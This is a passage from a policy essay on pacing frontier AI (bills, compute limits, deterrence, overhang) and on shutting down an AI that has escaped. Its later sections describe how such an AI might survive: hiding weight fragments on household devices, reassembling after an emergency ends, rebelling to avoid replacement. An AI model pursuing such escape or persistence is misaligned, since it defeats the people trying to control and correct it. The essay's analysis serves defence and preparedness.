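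Even honest figures are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 96. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. This is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

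Limits on capability itself would cover every stage of training, but they need good tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Different measures can give different answers about whether progress is speeding up. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend, while two indices of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Regulators would do better to set limits on several measures and require a company to stop when it reaches any one of those limits.

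### Bills in Congress and talks with China

The draft SAFE AI Act is the first US bill to directly address the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI, a government centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Two Democrats and a Republican announced the bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December.

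The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If efficiency triples every year, a given amount of computation will by then do what takes five times as much today. If Congress wrote a limit on inputs into the law now, it would be badly out of date when it took effect. Letting CAISI set the numbers later avoids this.

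Two other bills would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That comes late for limiting capability growth, since a model can help build its successor before its release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. She introduced the original in July with Representative Jay Obernolte and other members of both parties, as his office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version.

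None of these bills is law. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three earlier Senate efforts, including a ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wanted. None of the three had a date for a vote.

Some of the companies now ask for limits themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company does have an obvious interest in rules that preserve its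 lead, which is a good reason to have legislators set the limits rather than to go without them.

A national law doesn't bind other countries. After a state visit in September, the White House announced an incident hotline with China. Amodei welcomes the hotline, which could help the two governments handle an accident but doesn't restrict how much computation either country uses. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. A treaty restricting computation would need something like the chip inspections described above, because neither government would trust the other to comply without them.

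### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States might also restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state which tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. Rivals have a motive because the state could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see into them.

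RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr disputed the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in a 2025 commentary. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody can see, while MAIM depends on attacking first to stop a rival from gaining a capability. A state would have to judge how close the rival was and whether sabotage would work. Striking too early might start an unnecessary war, and waiting might let the rival gain the capability.

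The criticism seems right, and efficiency gains make the problem worse. A project that needs 290,000 chips is hard to hide from spies and satellites, but one that needs a few thousand could fit in an ordinary data centre. Sabotage also destroys equipment and training runs but leaves the ideas intact, so the project can start again.

Fear of losing also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, an agent whose ordinary alternative was worth 60 out of 100 took the risk only if its chance of success was above 60%. A state might reason the same way. If it believes a rival is about to dominate it, its ordinary alternative may be worth only 10, and it will then race ahead if its chance of success is above 10%. Deterrence is therefore most likely to fail when two states are closely matched and both expect a breakthrough soon.

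### Leaving the field to the least careful developer

The most common objection to all these measures is that they only cause delay. If careful developers slow down, careless ones will overtake them, and somebody will build the same AI a little later with less concern for safety. Amodei gives a version of this objection as a reason not to pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

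Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that limits on US companies would also slow China. Chinese companies learn partly by training their models on the output of American ones, and they would have less to copy or steal. Suppose a rival is eight months behind and gets half of its progress by copying. If the leader stops for a year, the rival catches up after eight months. With nobody left to copy, it makes only two months' progress in the remaining four. The leader would have made 12 months' progress without the pause, so the pause delays the world's most advanced AI by ten months. However, the rival, which is less careful, then owns that AI.

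Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse the rival's precautions are and on what people did with the ten months. The rival might also invest more once it saw a chance to win. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one company or country, much weaker against a pause shorter than the leader's advantage, and weaker still against a limit that covers everyone with enough chips to matter. Partly for this reason, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter that Lifland and colleagues discuss, to support an international effort.

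### A stock of unused chips and ideas

A limit can also let progress build up instead of preventing it, a problem researchers call overhang. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years, while the number of chips grows tenfold and methods become nine times more efficient. When the freeze ends, a company can train a model with the equivalent of 90 times as much computation as before. The total growth is no larger than it would have been otherwise, but it comes in one step.

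This matters because several other defences rely on gradual growth. A ninetyfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so a tripwire that allows for only three would miss most of them. Developers would also have no intermediate models to learn from. OpenAI's record for 2026 may show what the release of such a stock looks like, if gw is right about the cause.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every proposal for slowing down AI creates some overhang. They argue that the overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster growth that follows does more harm than the extra time did good, and that governments might never release the whole overhang at once. Regulators could raise the cap threefold at a time, with tests in between, so a ninetyfold overhang would take four or five steps to use up. But a company that broke the rules, or someone who stole its unpublished methods,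 could take all the steps at once.

A safer approach is to keep the stock small. Without new chips, the jump in this example would be ninefold instead of ninetyfold. Larsen and colleagues also want to restrict research on pretraining methods, which would make the jump smaller still. Enforcing such restrictions is much more intrusive than counting chips. Barnett and colleagues' list of enforcement methods includes tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers.

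### What the time could buy

Some preparations need years of work and have a recognisable end. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to replace their vulnerable cryptography by mid-2027, and it would clearly be better if AI systems able to exploit it arrived after that date. The same goes for repairing known software flaws, extending verified software to more of the systems that confine an AI, and getting every DNA supplier to check its orders. Yudkowsky objects that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to a superintelligence. This objection applies fully to time spent studying the goals of current models, but not to these preparations, because they don't depend on lessons from weak systems.

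Delaying more capable AI and putting more effort into defences can substitute for each other. If a defence needs 300 person-years of work and 100 people are working on it, it will take three years. If the AI it is meant to stop is 18 months away, developers can either double the number of people or halve the rate at which capability grows. Slowing down helps more when extra people can't speed up the work, such as replacing equipment in power stations.

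People who defend a limit as a way of buying time should be able to show what they are buying. They could publish figures such as these before the limit starts, with a target for each:

- the share of important systems that have moved to the new cryptography
- the number of serious known software flaws that nobody has repaired
- the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that a company's monitors catch, when outsiders plant it in models trained to hide it
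- whether outside evaluators can tell if a model has crossed a company's own threshold, which METR couldn't do for automated research in November

Money, staff and computing power spent on safety are weaker evidence, because they measure effort rather than results. It would be a bad sign if companies raised the limit on schedule while these figures didn't change, or if their stocks of unused chips grew faster than anything on the list improved. Pachocki's proposal rightly ties the next step to a milestone instead of a date, but it doesn't yet specify exactly what the milestone is or who would decide that a company had reached it.

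## Shutting down an AI that has already spread

Some of the extra time could go into preparing for an AI that has escaped and copied itself onto computers around the world. This is the hardest case for defenders, because they can no longer contain the AI in a sandbox, and switching off any one computer leaves the other copies running.

In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his warning and quotes a sceptic who says that recent "rogue" agents did what they were trained to do, in badly secured sandboxes. *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026) covers a later warning about botnets, or networks of hijacked computers. A botnet run by AI might have no central point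 to shut off, though one expert detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three options the United States might be able to use against an AI that has already spread, acting alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, so a government might accept enormous damage to stop it.

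### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics connected to them. Where the pulse is strongest, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up about 500 volts. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold. Large data centres, the main targets, may be particularly well shielded.

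Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses could also destroy the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

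He concludes that this may not be a viable option, and even that seems too optimistic. A government that knew which data centres the AI was using could cut their power instead. Without that knowledge, it would have to wreck whole continents and still couldn't be sure of hitting the AI.

### Turning off the internet

A shutdown of the internet is meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. The internet has no off switch, but Vermeer describes three ways to disrupt it:

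| Method | Who would have to cooperate | How the AI might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Have the largest networks stop announcing which addresses they can reach | Nearly all of these networks' owners, most of them probably outside the US | Set up its own routes through smaller and private networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them based in the US | Use the numerical addresses directly |
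| Disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks meet | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

Vermeer considers the root servers the easiest target. If they were shut down, most name lookups would fail after about a day, once the copies stored on other servers had expired. But people need domain names more than computers do, so this might hurt the defenders more than the AI. He thinks physically disconnecting the whole internet in time would be impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest points where networks meet, along with some important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would get through.

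A partial shutdown would hinder copying much more than coordination. Suppose it cuts the AI's connection from a billion bits a second to a million. Sending a one-terabyte copy of itself would then take 93 days instead of just over two hours, but sending a 1,000-character instruction would still take less than a hundredth of a second.

Hospitals, banks, traffic control and many power and water systems depend on the internet, so shutting it down would disrupt them. The people trying to remove the AI would also have to organise their work without internet access.

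### Releasing another AI to fight it

Vermeer's third option is to use AI tools against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would break into computers and use up the processing time the AI needs. Another kind would find copies of the AI and delete them. This second kind could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power from many small devices.

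However, tight control might leave a hunter AI too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too. Its makers could build in a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had spread worldwide, which makes prevention very important, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, because they don't have worldwide reach, so his conclusion doesn't mean that every shutdown would fail.

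### Copies that survive the shutdown

Even a successful shutdown might only pause the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. If people restore power and networks before removing the AI, they face the same problem again, and the AI may have learned from its first attempt.

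In one of his examples, the AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on ordinary people's devices. It also leaves behind a small program that reads the news and reassembles the AI when it finds reports that the emergency is ending.

Making spare copies of the pieces is cheap. If a one-terabyte AI divides itself into 100 pieces and puts each on 100 devices, it needs 10,000 devices with ten gigabytes of free space. Even if a cleanup wipes 90% of them at random, the chance that at least one copy of every piece survives is

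(1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7%

Running the AI is harder than storing it. Gruetzemacher admits that an AI spread over household devices might be extremely slow. Authorities could therefore restore hospitals and phones first, and large data centres last, after checking them in a restricted "safe mode". Replacing the computers and network equipment would be safer still, but he doubts anyone would do it except after a near-existential disaster.

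### Cutting the power while the AI is in known places

A shutdown is much more likely to succeed before the AI has spread so widely. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) think people would most want to cut the power to a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. But they find that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this both quickly and lawfully. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

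Physical obstacles could also make a shutdown difficult. Officials might not know where the AI was running, and in two recent events, backup power kept data centres going after they lost their connection to the grid. An emergency halting order, like those in the draft SAFE AI Act, would not by itself turn off backup diesel generators. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI rather than on how to do it.

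These are ordinary problems that can be solved beforehand. Governments could require a hand-operated switch that cuts off both grid and backup power, and inspectors could test it. The switch shouldn't work over a network, since a hacker could then use it to cause blackouts. Gruetzemacher suggests similar switches for large power plants and would require two people to approve a restart in person.

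### Plans made before the emergency

Officials would also need to determine quickly what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack through vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second half, set a week later.

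The players wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack and to work closely with China if an AI had, but they couldn't do both. They also didn't know which systems to unplug first, or whether the government could shut them down. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second half.

There is no agreed threshold for starting an emergency response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend shared criteria for detecting a loss of control, clear steps for escalation and regular practice. They warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according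 to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Against a hostile AI, he prefers deliberate steps, first isolating one data centre, then shutting down networks, and finally cutting power. He generally opposes automating the power cut because a false alarm could be catastrophic.

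He suggests taking each step when the AI is doing about as much damage as the step itself would cause. Officials would also have to allow for uncertainty. If p is the chance that the threat is real, r the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the loss it would prevent and C the cost of the shutdown, then shutting down is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

With p = 50%, r = 20% and L = 1,000, the left side is 100. A shutdown is therefore worth it if it does 80 units of harm, but not if it does 150. Preparations that reduce the harm from a shutdown can make it worth doing, even if they have no effect on the AI. They may also make the threat of a shutdown more credible to an AI deciding whether to rebel, though an AI that expects its makers to replace it soon may still rebel.

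### Preparations that are useful without a rogue AI

Smith and colleagues report that the players looked for "no-regret" measures, which would help whoever had launched the attack. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The players also wanted backup systems for infrastructure and discussed manual backups. Several such preparations would be valuable even if no AI ever rebelled:

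| Preparation | Other failures it helps with | Weak point against a capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls for power and water | Faulty updates, storms, ordinary hackers | Staff must still know how to use them |
| Offline backups of data and software | Ransomware, fires, mistakes | The backup may already contain hostile code |
| Stores of food, medicine and fuel | Wars, epidemics, crop failures | They run out |
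| Fewer people with access to dangerous materials | Terrorists, thieves, accidents | The AI may find other materials |

A smaller disruption of this kind happened in 2024, when a cybersecurity company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices. Ortutay cites it as an example of how much depends on a few suppliers. Being able to work on paper for several days would have helped a hospital then, and would also help in an internet shutdown.

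If an AI hid in a system in March and people discovered it in June, restoring an offline backup from May would bring it back. Operators should therefore keep copies from several dates and practise restoring them on clean machines.

Giving fewer people access to dangerous germs makes it less likely that an AI can persuade someone to release one. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of persuading any one person, independently of the others, and any of 500 people can release a dangerous germ from a laboratory. The AI then has a 99.3% chance of finding someone who will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%, and if two of those 20 have to act together, it is 1.7%. Limiting access and requiring two people to act together also make it harder for a terrorist to find accomplices. As with the keyholders, these measures would fail against a trick that works on everyone.

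Food and fuel matter because a shutdown depends partly on whether people can last longer without power than the AI can. If a data centre has fuel for two days and the local hospitals have fuel for one, cutting the power kills patients before it stops the AI. If the hospitals have fuel for five days, the authorities can wait for the data centre to run out. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although no state has acted on their work.

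Preparation stops helping once an AI has its own power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them, because the AI could outlast any stockpile. Shutting down the systems people depend on would then hurt them more than it hurt the AI.

### The case that there is too much to harden

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that an AI could use much of the modern world to harm people. Besides using weapons, it could poison food and water, cause accidents at nuclear plants or hijack self-driving cars. Protecting all of this by adding layers of trustworthy people looks unrealistic.

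Defenders should first protect the few places that an attacker could use to cause mass death. A hijacked car can kill a few people, while an engineered germ might kill millions. Hardening those places also raises the capability an attacker needs, which helps most when the AI's lead over the defenders is small.

The same commentary points out that hardening would protect people from terrorists, hostile states and companies as well as from rogue AI. It would also help against open-source models whose safeguards someone had removed, whereas making the leading companies' models safe would not.

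Security upgrades may take years, and AI may improve faster than that. Quick measures solve part of the problem. A laboratory can shorten its access list in a week, for example, but replacing a country's power equipment takes much longer. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months, the slow upgrades would come too late unless they were started earlier or AI progress was slowed.

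Leaders may also not act, since many of them doubt the threat. The no-regret measures have an advantage here because they also help in ordinary emergencies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further and makes resilience a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

An AI might not need to defeat everyone, which is a harder problem. In the commentary's simplest scenario, it kills 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. Hardening can reduce the number of ways to carry out such an attack, but it gives people no way to respond once the AI has a working weapon and can credibly threaten to use it again. A shutdown might even make things worse if the AI had set the weapon to go off when it lost contact with the AI.

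There is also no general defense against weapons that nobody has foreseen. Gruetzemacher proposes monitoring the equipment used for genetic engineering and for assembling materials atom by atom. This would help if a new weapon required that equipment, but one based on unknown science might not need anything that people had thought to monitor.
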